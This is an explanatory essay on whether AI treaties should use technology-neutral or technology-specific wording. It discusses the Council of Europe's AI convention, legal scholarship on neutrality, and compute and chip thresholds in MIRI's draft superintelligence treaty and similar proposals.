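# Technology-neutral and technology-specific wording in AI treaties

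## What it means for a treaty to name a technology or leave it unnamed

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, and changing it usually takes the consent of the states that joined it. States writing a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) must therefore choose carefully the words that define what it covers. Technology-neutral wording states a result, a risk or a function without naming the technology that produces it. Technology-specific wording names a technical feature, such as a type of model, a chip or an amount of computation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, relies mostly on neutral wording, while some draft treaties by researchers set numerical limits on computation.

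### One aim in three wordings

Suppose a group of states wants to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. Their drafters could write any of these clauses:

- a harm clause: "prevent AI systems from causing catastrophic harm"
- a capability clause: "do not build systems able to do X"
- a compute clause: "no training run above 10^24 FLOP"

The harm clause is an outcome-based obligation, a duty to bring about or prevent a result that leaves the means open. If one state accuses another of breaking it, an international court, an arbitration panel or the parties themselves must judge whether the harm was catastrophic, whether an AI system caused it and whether the accused state did enough to stop it. Most of the evidence appears only after the damage. Drafters can make the duty apply earlier by making it risk-based, so that it becomes stricter as the likelihood and severity of harm rise, but then whoever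 decides the dispute must weigh forecasts that experts may disagree on. The advantage of the clause is that it hardly goes out of date. It would cover a machine built on principles nobody has thought of yet, as long as people still called it an AI system.

Under the capability clause, testers decide whether a system is forbidden. X might be "copy themselves to other computers without permission", and the evidence would be a record of what happened when testers gave a system that task. A success shows that the system can do X, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may have given poor instructions or too few tools. The drafters would also have to specify whether "able" means with the safety filters on or off, and alone or connected to other software. The clause goes out of date if a danger appears that nobody listed or if better defences make X harmless.

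The compute clause uses several technical terms. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count is a total, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions, which takes additional computation.

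An inspector can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware. If a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and in practice runs at 40% of that speed, a thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The other starts from the model. For the usual design of language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

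where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens comes to about 10^24 FLOP. The evidence is therefore chip records, electricity use and facts about the model, and an inspector can decide the case before anyone comes to harm. The number can still lose its point while remaining perfectly measurable. That happens if developers learn to get the same abilities from less training, or if they shift the work to inference, which the clause does not count.

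### What people have meant by "technology neutrality"

The phrase "technology neutrality" was used early on in the regulation of telecommunications and information technology. In a 2002 text, which Whitley quotes in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*, the EU asked national regulators to prefer rules that neither impose a particular type of technology nor discriminate in its favour. The idea spread faster than agreement on what it meant. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that people who called for neutrality used the word in "a number of divergent senses", and asked whether it achieved what legislators wanted.

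Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, read technology neutrality mainly as advice to legislators. On this reading, a law should be abstract enough about technology to last, but still give sufficient legal certainty, so that people can know in advance what it requires of them. These two aims are in tension. For Koops, how abstract a law should be depends on the goal of the regulation, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. The harm clause would last well but give little certainty, because a government could try to comply for years without knowing whether it was doing enough.

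Maxwell and Bourreau, a lawyer and an economist, distinguish three meanings of "technology neutrality" in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*. The first is that a technical requirement should describe the result and let companies choose how to reach it, as when a radio rule limits interference without prescribing a transmission technology. The second is that the same principles should apply whatever the technology. This was a large change for European telecoms in 2002, when telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules. The third is that the state should not pick technological winners. Europe picked one in the 1990s when it imposed the GSM standard for mobile telephones to create a single market for handsets and services.

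All three meanings apply to an AI treaty, and a clause can satisfy one but fail another. The compute clause applies the same limit to every kind of model, but it restricts an input without specifying a result. A ban on one type of chip would fail all three, and if only one country made that chip, the ban would also skew competition between states, whatever the drafters intended.

### Equal treatment and long life

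People usually expect neutral drafting to serve two aims: treating competing technologies fairly, and keeping the law workable after those technologies are gone. Ojanen, in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, describes the EU principle as not favouring or discriminating against any technology, and examines it as a way to keep legislation adaptable. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, challenges the assumption that drafting laws around general characteristics secures both longevity and equality. Hildebrandt (2013), writing on data protection, separates the two aims into "innovation" (the law should not favour particular designs) and "sustainability" (it should not become outdated), and adds a third, "compensation" (lawmakers may need technology-specific law to restore rights that a new technology weakens).

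Wording can easily achieve one of the two aims, equal treatment and durability, without the other. A cap of 10^24 FLOP treats all developers and model designs alike, but it may be out of date within a few years. *Technological Neutrality* (Craig, 2016), an article on copyright, examines the opposite case, a durable law with unequal effects. Canadian law gives copyright owners the right to reproduce a work "in any material form". This wording has lasted well because it covers copying by photocopier or computer as readily as copying by hand. But traditional broadcasters made only a few incidental copies of a work to put it on air, while digital broadcasters make far more because their equipment requires it. In a 2015 case between the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and the licensing body SODRAC, the majority of Canada's Supreme Court held that these copies were reproductions like any others.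 The newer technology therefore triggered the owner's right many more times, even though the law's wording and the essential activity had not changed.

The majority tried to correct for this in its ruling on royalties, holding that technologies that draw the same value from copies should be treated the same. Craig thinks the majority should have applied neutrality earlier, in deciding whether broadcasters needed a licence for such copies at all. Justice Abella, in dissent, would have allowed no separate royalties for copies that exist only because broadcasting technically requires them.

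Craig finds different ideas of what a neutral reading is behind the dispute. A restrictive reading applies the words of the statute to whatever the new machine does, so any copy it makes counts as a copy. An intermediate reading, known as functional equivalence, treats two technologies alike when they perform the same function. Its weakness is that the result depends on the comparison one picks. In a 2014 American case, lawyers could aptly liken the internet television service Aereo either to a cable company, which would make it liable, or to a home video recorder, which would not. Craig prefers an expansive reading, which starts from the purpose of the law and works out which rights would serve that purpose under present conditions. The balance then needs resetting each time technology disturbs it, which Craig, borrowing from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, calls "equilibrium adjustment". Some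 of these adjustments may themselves be technology-specific. Craig doubts that any law is truly neutral and describes neutrality as a "normative quest".

One objection is that a principle this loose would let any ruling pass as neutral. Craig replies that a guiding principle is useful if it directs judges to the right question, even if it does not dictate the answer. That is a fair reply for a country with a supreme court, which can readjust copyright whenever a case comes before it. It is less reassuring for a treaty, because the parties may not have accepted any court's jurisdiction over their disputes. Without a court, they have to agree among themselves on what the old words now require. If Craig is right that neutral words need regular adjustment, an AI treaty that uses them also needs somebody with the authority to adjust them.

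### Rules, standards and the fire door

Someone must eventually give a general clause precise content. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from standards by when this happens. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or other adjudicator supplies the content of a standard afterwards.

A law on fire doors can set a standard or a rule. "The door must be reasonably safe" is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court has ruled on a particular door. "The door must hold back a fire for 30 minutes" and "the door must be solid oak, 50 millimetres thick" are both rules.

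Regulators also divide these examples into design standards and performance standards. A design standard prescribes the means, here the oak and its thickness, while a performance standard prescribes the result, here the 30 minutes, and leaves the material to the builder. The 30-minute requirement is therefore both technology-neutral and precise, although in debates about AI, neutral wording is often vague. A capability clause with an agreed test would resemble the 30-minute door, the harm clause resembles the reasonably safe door, and the compute clause is closer to the oak door.

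Kaplow's main point is that rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out the content in advance, while standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for the people who must interpret them before acting and for the adjudicators who apply them to past conduct. People are also more likely to behave as a rule requires if they can find out cheaply what it means for their plans. For a treaty, drafting is a one-time cost, but the cost of interpretation recurs. Even if a tribunal never heard a case under the harm clause, every government would have to interpret it each time a company in its territory planned a more powerful model.

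Because lawmakers fix rules in advance, they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop a very large but harmless weather model and allow a smaller model trained to help design pathogens. Drafters can reduce these errors by adding exceptions, such as one for weather forecasting. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate choice from when its content is decided, so a rule can be simple or complex.

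Maxwell and Bourreau generally prefer performance standards to design standards. Design standards build in the regulator's choice of technology, which can quickly become outdated, shut out competing solutions and reward the companies that lobbied for it. Performance standards may leave small companies guessing which equipment will comply, though some regulations ease this by listing acceptable examples without excluding others. Checking compliance can also cost the regulator more. Maxwell and Bourreau therefore make an exception where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is great, such as in nuclear power plant safety. A treaty against AI catastrophe would plausibly fall under the same exception, so the preference for performance standards cannot simply carry over from telecoms.

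### A matter of degree

Few real provisions are entirely technology-neutral or entirely technology-specific. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that even a law that names no technology assumes a particular one, and that the assumption becomes visible when a new technology doesn't fit it. Birnhack therefore proposes to "reverse engineer" such laws by reading them closely to find which technology they assume. Whitley gives an example from surveillance law. Some regulations on intercepting e-mail assumed that officials would inspect SMTP traffic, the protocol mail programs and servers use to send messages, and became problematic once most people read their mail in a web browser.

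Since 2009 EU law has in principle let radio licence holders choose their technology. But Maxwell and Bourreau point out that engineers divide up the spectrum with one or more technologies in mind. A channel with a return path, for example, suits two-way communication and is of little use for broadcasting, whatever the licence permits.

A drafter could narrow an AI treaty's wording in steps, from "computer systems" to "AI systems", then to "general-purpose AI models" (models that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies can build into many products), then to "models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP", and finally to models trained on a named chip. Each step makes it easier to tell what the treaty covers, but also makes it more likely that a later technology will fall outside it.

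The compute clause is more neutral than it looks, since it applies to any chip and any model design. But it still contains a picture of the kind Birnhack describes, because the term "training run" implies that developers build a model's abilities in one bounded period and release the model afterwards. If a system kept learning for as long as people used it, an inspector would have no obvious point at which to add up the compute.

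## The case for technology-neutral obligations

Supporters of neutral wording want a treaty to assume as little as possible about the technology. They argue that a duty stated in terms of results or risks will still apply when today's models are no longer used. They also argue that it leaves engineers free to choose their methods, because no technique is lawful or unlawful in itself, and that governments can accept it more easily, because each can carry it out through its existing laws, agencies and courts. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, is the fullest attempt to put these arguments into practice. It aims to keep the design and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

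The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated its AI convention from 2022 to 2024. The Council is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, and countries outside Europe had already joined its treaties on data protection and cybercrime. It says on its website that the AI convention "does not regulate technology and is essentially technology-neutral", so that it can last.

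### Breadth before depth

Before negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, an expert committee considered whether it should be an ordinary convention, with concrete obligations and rights for individuals, or a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis of the treaty, reports that the committee saw advantages in a framework because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

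*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) assessment that draws on interviews with negotiators and observers, reports that what states were willing to accept dominated the talks. Negotiators had to trade precise provisions against the number of states likely to join. The European Commission and many EU governments chose wider membership. They could accept general wording because the EU's own AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. The United States had no comparable law, and the Biden administration could not promise more than existing American law allowed, so it also pressed for high-level principles. General wording thus allowed the EU and the United States to accept the same text despite their different domestic laws.

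Companies that attended the talks raised few objections. That supports the claim that general wording is easy to accept, but it also suggests that they expected the treaty to change little. Hoxtell reports that they realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

### A definition both certain and flexible

In Article 2 of the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that has a stated or unstated objective and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, which adopted it in November 2023 for its non-binding AI principles. In the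 treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says it borrowed the wording because of the quality of the OECD's work and because it is useful for governments to use the same terms in different agreements.

The drafters used the word "infers" to separate AI from simpler software that only carries out rules people have written. For example, two programs might check welfare claims for fraud. The first follows instructions that officials wrote, such as "flag any claim that gives a foreign bank account". The second learned from thousands of old cases which claims to flag. Only the second is an AI system under Article 2, whether it uses a neural network, a decision tree or a method not yet invented, and however much computation it uses.

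The drafters wanted this definition to provide legal certainty while remaining "sufficiently abstract and flexible to stay valid despite future technological developments", according to the explanatory report. A party may make the definition more specific in national law, as long as it doesn't narrow the scope. A tribunal could also give "infers" the meaning it has at the time of the dispute, which lawyers call evolutionary interpretation.

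Even so, the definition is not entirely neutral. The first program, which applies a rule that officials wrote themselves, can wrongly cut off a family's income just as easily as the second, but the convention covers only the second. The two programs should be treated alike under the standard of functional equivalence that Craig discusses in copyright law. The drafters had a practical reason to limit the definition, since the treaty would otherwise have applied to almost every computer a government owns. But the limit depends on how the software works, which makes no difference to the family's loss. Human rights law still protects a family harmed by the first program, though without the extra duties that the convention attaches to AI.

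### From design to retirement

The convention's duties apply to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The drafters meant this to cover everything from a system's design to its retirement, no matter who does it. They deliberately did not list the activities in the treaty because, as they explain in the explanatory report, the relevant activities may depend on the type of technology and may change over time. The report gives eight examples: planning and design, data collection and processing, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. Developers may repeat these steps or take them in a different order.

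A closed list of activities could have become badly outdated. Drafters in 2015 would hardly have thought to include writing instructions for a general-purpose chatbot, yet a short set of instructions can now turn the same model into a benefits adviser or a recruiter. The lifecycle approach also works better than a compute limit for systems that keep learning during use, because the convention's duties apply before, during and after the learning.

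Article 3(3) leaves a gap early in the lifecycle. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle comply as well. Hoxtell reports that civil society groups wanted binding duties during research, while governments feared that these would stifle innovation. A treaty against AI catastrophe could not safely copy the exception, because a dangerous model could cause harm or be stolen before release.

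### Measures in proportion to the risk

Article 1(2) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures to carry out the convention. These must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The obligation is risk-based, so a system that advises judges on prison sentences calls for stricter treatment than a spam filter. The convention does not rank systems, however, and each party has to make its own ranking.

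The word "maintain" means that a party can rely on laws it already has. Those laws may be specific to AI or "horizontal", meaning they apply whatever the technology, as most laws against discrimination do. The explanatory report mentions options ranging from legislation to administrative circulars, non-binding guidance and industry agreements. One country can therefore pass an AI statute while another relies on its equality law and its courts, and both may comply. This flexibility is the main way neutral wording accommodates different legal systems.

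Stoyanova shows that the convention's first draft, from June 2022, was more specific, with several levels of risk and measures attached to each, including bans for unacceptable risks. Negotiators removed the levels within months, and because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot document why. Stoyanova argues that the resulting duties are not necessarily weaker. They apply to every system that fits the convention's definition, whereas under the EU AI Act a system in a sensitive area can escape the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". This wider coverage is an advantage only if the general duties impose real requirements.

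### One obligation in practice

Article 16, on managing risks, contains some of the convention's most detailed duties. The table lists what the article requires and what it leaves open.

| Subject | What a party must do | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate them | The method, who applies it, and whether to concentrate on certain categories of system |
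| Timing | Make the measures apply repeatedly through the lifecycle, with monitoring | How often to repeat an assessment |
| Records | Include documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | The level of detail and whether to publish |
| People affected | Consider their views "where appropriate" | When this is appropriate and whom to ask |
| Testing | Require it "where appropriate" before first use and after significant changes | When to test, how, and what result is good enough |
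| Bans | Assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another measure for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Which uses are incompatible and how to respond |

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to use the second fraud program. If national measures did not provide for any risk assessment or any record of the risks, the party would be in breach, and other parties could establish this from its laws and files. But suppose the ministry tests the program, finds that it wrongly flags single mothers twice as often as other claimants, adjusts it slightly and starts using it. Article 16(3) requires measures that "seek to ensure" that harms are "adequately addressed", but it gives no error rate or test of adequacy. Article 16 alone therefore does not settle whether the ministry did enough, though a national court might find a breach of discrimination law, to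 which the convention's article on equality refers.

According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted this article to ensure a uniform approach to assessing risks, which is difficult to combine with their assumption that the parties "are best placed to make relevant regulatory choices". The Council of Europe has tried to reconcile the two with HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it developed with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Hoxtell expects HUDERIA to make national practice more consistent. But its use is voluntary and it adapts to each context, so two governments could apply it to the same program and reach different conclusions.

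### Loose wording or exemptions?

Critics consider the convention too broad and full of caveats. During the talks, groups including AlgorithmWatch and Access Now warned that without enforceable rights it could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. Many of its obligations are qualified. For example, under Article 13, each party "is called upon" to enable controlled environments for testing AI, "as appropriate". Under Article 15, a party must only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

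In the November 2025 GPPi assessment, Hoxtell concludes that technology-neutral principles make the convention more robust, but that its treatment of private companies and national security will probably limit its effectiveness. Hoxtell also expects the flexible wording to produce uneven implementation and possibly blind spots. The evidence for robustness is thinner than the evidence for these limits. It consists largely of the drafters' intentions and a comparison with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, for which Hoxtell cites a Council of Europe official. The cybercrime convention had 76 parties by 2025, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), an introduction by Rotenberg, a member of the committees that developed the AI convention. That is an encouraging precedent, but the AI convention has not yet been tested by any new technology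 while in force.

Some of the treaty's vagueness has little to do with technology neutrality. The first draft gave people a right to human review and a right to know that they were interacting with an AI system. Stoyanova shows that negotiators later removed these and other concrete rights. Neither of the two rights named a technique, so the text that replaced them was less precise but no more technology-neutral.

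The treatment of private companies is a different problem. A party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the first option, which the EU will carry out through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose the second. The explanatory report calls the duty to address private risks binding, so Hoxtell slightly overstates the case in describing the arrangement as an exemption for most private-sector activity. But the same passage allows voluntary measures, so a government that only encouraged companies to behave well could claim to have acted. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign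 first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* that this choice makes the treaty "not especially legally binding".

The convention exempts national security more clearly. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect other international law, and national defence is excluded entirely. Ordinary police work is still covered. Hoxtell found that the main negotiators took opposite sides on the two exceptions. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, which the United States refused. The United States wanted it to cover national security, so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then excuse their worst practices on security grounds, but the EU's negotiators had no mandate to agree.

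These disputes were about whom the treaty should bind and for what purposes, and they could have arisen with any kind of wording. "No training run above 10^24 FLOP, except for national security" is a precise rule, but it would let every army train models of any size. If the convention had neither exception, Article 16 would apply to intelligence agencies and every company, but each party would still decide how much testing is enough.

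That remaining discretion does come partly from neutral wording, because a useful numerical limit is harder to set when a clause covers more techniques and uses. Drafters could set a numerical limit on errors without naming any technology, just as they can set a numerical standard for a fire door. But Article 16 covers fraud checks, border control and chatbots, and one limit would not suit all three.

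### The drafters' reply

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, has argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", anchored in shared values but adaptable to each country's legal framework. According to the explanatory report, the drafters deliberately chose general principles that parties could apply flexibly "in a variety of rapidly changing contexts". The report also notes that the convention creates no new human rights. It applies rights that states have already accepted, and each state has detailed law and courts to enforce them. On this view, "consistent with human rights" is much less vague than it looks, because decades of judgments have clarified its meaning.

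This is the drafters' best argument, but its success depends on how much existing human rights law can settle about AI. Stoyanova doubts that it settles enough. Human rights standards for AI are still undeveloped, and the study that preceded the treaty identified the lack of specific obligations as a gap the treaty should fill. Article 4, which requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, adds little detail. Stoyanova does expect the treaty's principles to help courts develop more concrete standards, so the drafters' argument may grow stronger. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The argument would be weaker for a treaty on catastrophic risk, because judges have no comparable case law on what counts as losing control of an AI system.

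The convention also gives its parties a way to work out what its general wording requires. They will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend interpretations, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. The treaty text does not make these recommendations binding, so a government that disagrees with one can keep its own reading. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, in which states could later agree on the details they left out.

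### Signed but not in force

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and Uruguay. A signature shows support, but a treaty normally binds a signatory only after ratification. Of the 21, only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

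The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so in October the convention still needed four more ratifications, including those three. According to Computer Weekly, another three months must pass after the fifth ratification. The convention is therefore not in force as of December 2026, and it cannot be before 2027.

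This record only partly supports the argument about agreement. General wording attracted signatures from countries on four continents with quite different legal systems. But most of the negotiating states already shared a commitment to human rights and democracy, and China, India and Russia took no part. Wording also cannot protect a treaty from a change of government. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States, which signed under President Biden, will ratify under President Trump.

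### Weapons and human control

Diplomats have also used functional wording in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their working descriptions have centred on weapons that can select and attack a target without further human intervention. This wording is more neutral than the Council of Europe's definition of AI because it applies whether the software learned to recognise targets or follows rules that engineers wrote. But it also covers some missile-defence systems that armed forces have used for years, since these can fire automatically, so negotiators must either accept limits on them or write an exception.

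In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a much wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. None of these aims depends on a particular technology. Negotiators could make the duty to disclose incidents fairly precise by defining an incident and setting a deadline, but they would need to agree on a test for "control" before one government could show that another had lost it. The G20 includes China, India and Russia as well as the United States, so the negotiations will show whether governments that share fewer values than those that negotiated the convention can agree on technology-neutral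 wording.

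## The case for naming figures and hardware

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, do not trust each other enough to rely on general promises. A government that stops training larger models gives up a possible economic and military lead, and gains little safety if a rival carries on in secret. It will therefore accept limits only if it can recognise a breach in time to respond. Supporters of technology-specific wording conclude that a treaty should limit things inspectors can count, such as chips and arithmetic operations.

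If satellite images showed a large new data centre in a rival state, inspectors could check the site against a compute limit before any harm occurred. They could hardly check compliance with a duty to prevent catastrophic harm that early. A compute limit also protects states that comply with it, because they can answer a false accusation by opening their chip records. Proving that a system will never be dangerous would be nearly impossible.

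The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty on this basis. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips. They focus on hardware because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Another annotated version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has different institutions but the same main limits.

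### Four limits and the reasons for them

The draft measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Limit | What it applies to | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model | Ban |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Developers must report the run in advance and accept monitoring |
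| 16 H100-equivalents | A connected group of AI chips | Owners must keep the chips at declared, monitored sites |

The 10^24 FLOP limit is slightly below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues did not expect models trained below the limit with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case better methods produced more capable models with the same compute. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each.

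The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the parameters of many of them for anyone to copy. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop people from greatly improving them. The draft therefore treats any new training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

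Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless, so the draft allows training below that level without a report. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would let officials see whether smaller models were becoming more capable. The 10^22 threshold is also high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

The hardware limit follows from the training limits. If 16 H100s use 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run at half their maximum speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The time they need is

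10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

Somebody with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could reach the reporting threshold in a week, but reaching the banned level of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years, which is impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

A lower hardware limit would slow cheating further, but Scher and colleagues think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. They accept that the limit might have to fall from 16 chips to eight. According to a note in the *If Anyone Builds It* version, 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

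The draft also has to define a cluster, because otherwise an owner could divide 24 chips between two rooms and claim to have two small clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. Scher and colleagues also limit a cluster's total memory, to prevent developers from spreading one training run over many small clusters.

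The H100-equivalent is named after one product, but it is a unit of computing speed, so the treaty's rule also covers chips from Google or Huawei. Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they relied on a cluster's total computing capacity instead.

### Superintelligence defined by what it could do

The same draft contains some very general wording. Article I forbids the development of artificial superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This technology-neutral definition is based on capability and would cover a machine of any design. But an inspector could not apply it directly, because the only conclusive test would be whether the system destroyed humanity.

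Under Article II, the parties must presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence. An accusing state has to prove only the amount of compute, not what the model could do or what its developers intended. Because the presumption would also cover harmless projects, the draft allows officials to authorise exceptions for activities they consider safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

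Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute is a proxy for danger, so the case for using it depends on how closely the two are correlated. That correlation could fail if researchers found a kind of AI that needed few chips. For that reason, the draft's definition of AI covers more than machine learning, since a narrower definition might have encouraged developers to switch to other methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers.

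### Guesses in the text of a treaty

Both versions of the MIRI draft describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study, and say that such details would plausibly not appear in the treaty at all. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, leaves the specifics of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft includes the figures to make the text more concrete, and gives a technical body the power to change them, subject to approval by the coalition's leading members.

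A numerical limit can be workable even when the exact figure is a guess. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons would hardly have been more dangerous than one of 149. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty to show that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of general words.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit prevented arguments about what counted as a large nuclear test, but not about how large a particular test had been. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably breached the limit, relying on seismic estimates that some American scientists disputed. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. A FLOP limit could lead to similar arguments if inspectors had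 to estimate the size of a training run from outside the building.

### Four proposals, a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four concentrate on verification methods and leave the limits open. The other four, all from 2025, give figures: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

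| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | Clusters banned above (FLOP per second) | Clusters licensed or monitored from (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

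The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. At the speed assumed in the MIRI calculation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, but would need almost four months to reach 10^27. Training DeepSeek-V3 would have been illegal under the MIRI draft, but would have fallen below the threshold for the ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Under the other two proposals, its developers would not have needed a licence.

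The limits differ partly because the authors accept different levels of risk. Scher and colleagues set a deliberately low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would fail even if every state obeyed it, while a ban above 10^24 would work but would also forbid a great deal of harmless training. Enforcement also matters, because as the compute needed for a violation falls, more actors can commit one and the sites become harder to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

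Four proposals are too few to measure expert opinion, but a gap this large undermines the claim that a compute limit marks precisely where danger begins. The limit is precise only as a test of whether a developer has broken the rule. Negotiators who chose 10^24 or 10^27 would be making a political judgement about risk, and each government would have reason to favour a limit that suited its own companies.

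Agreeing on a number also leaves much to officials' judgement. In all three proposals with two training thresholds, the threshold for a ban is a hundred times the threshold for licensing or monitoring. Between the two, developers must ask for permission and officials decide what to allow. Under the MIRI draft, officials can halt a permitted run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase as open to argument as anything in the Council of Europe's convention.

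### Four problems in copyright law

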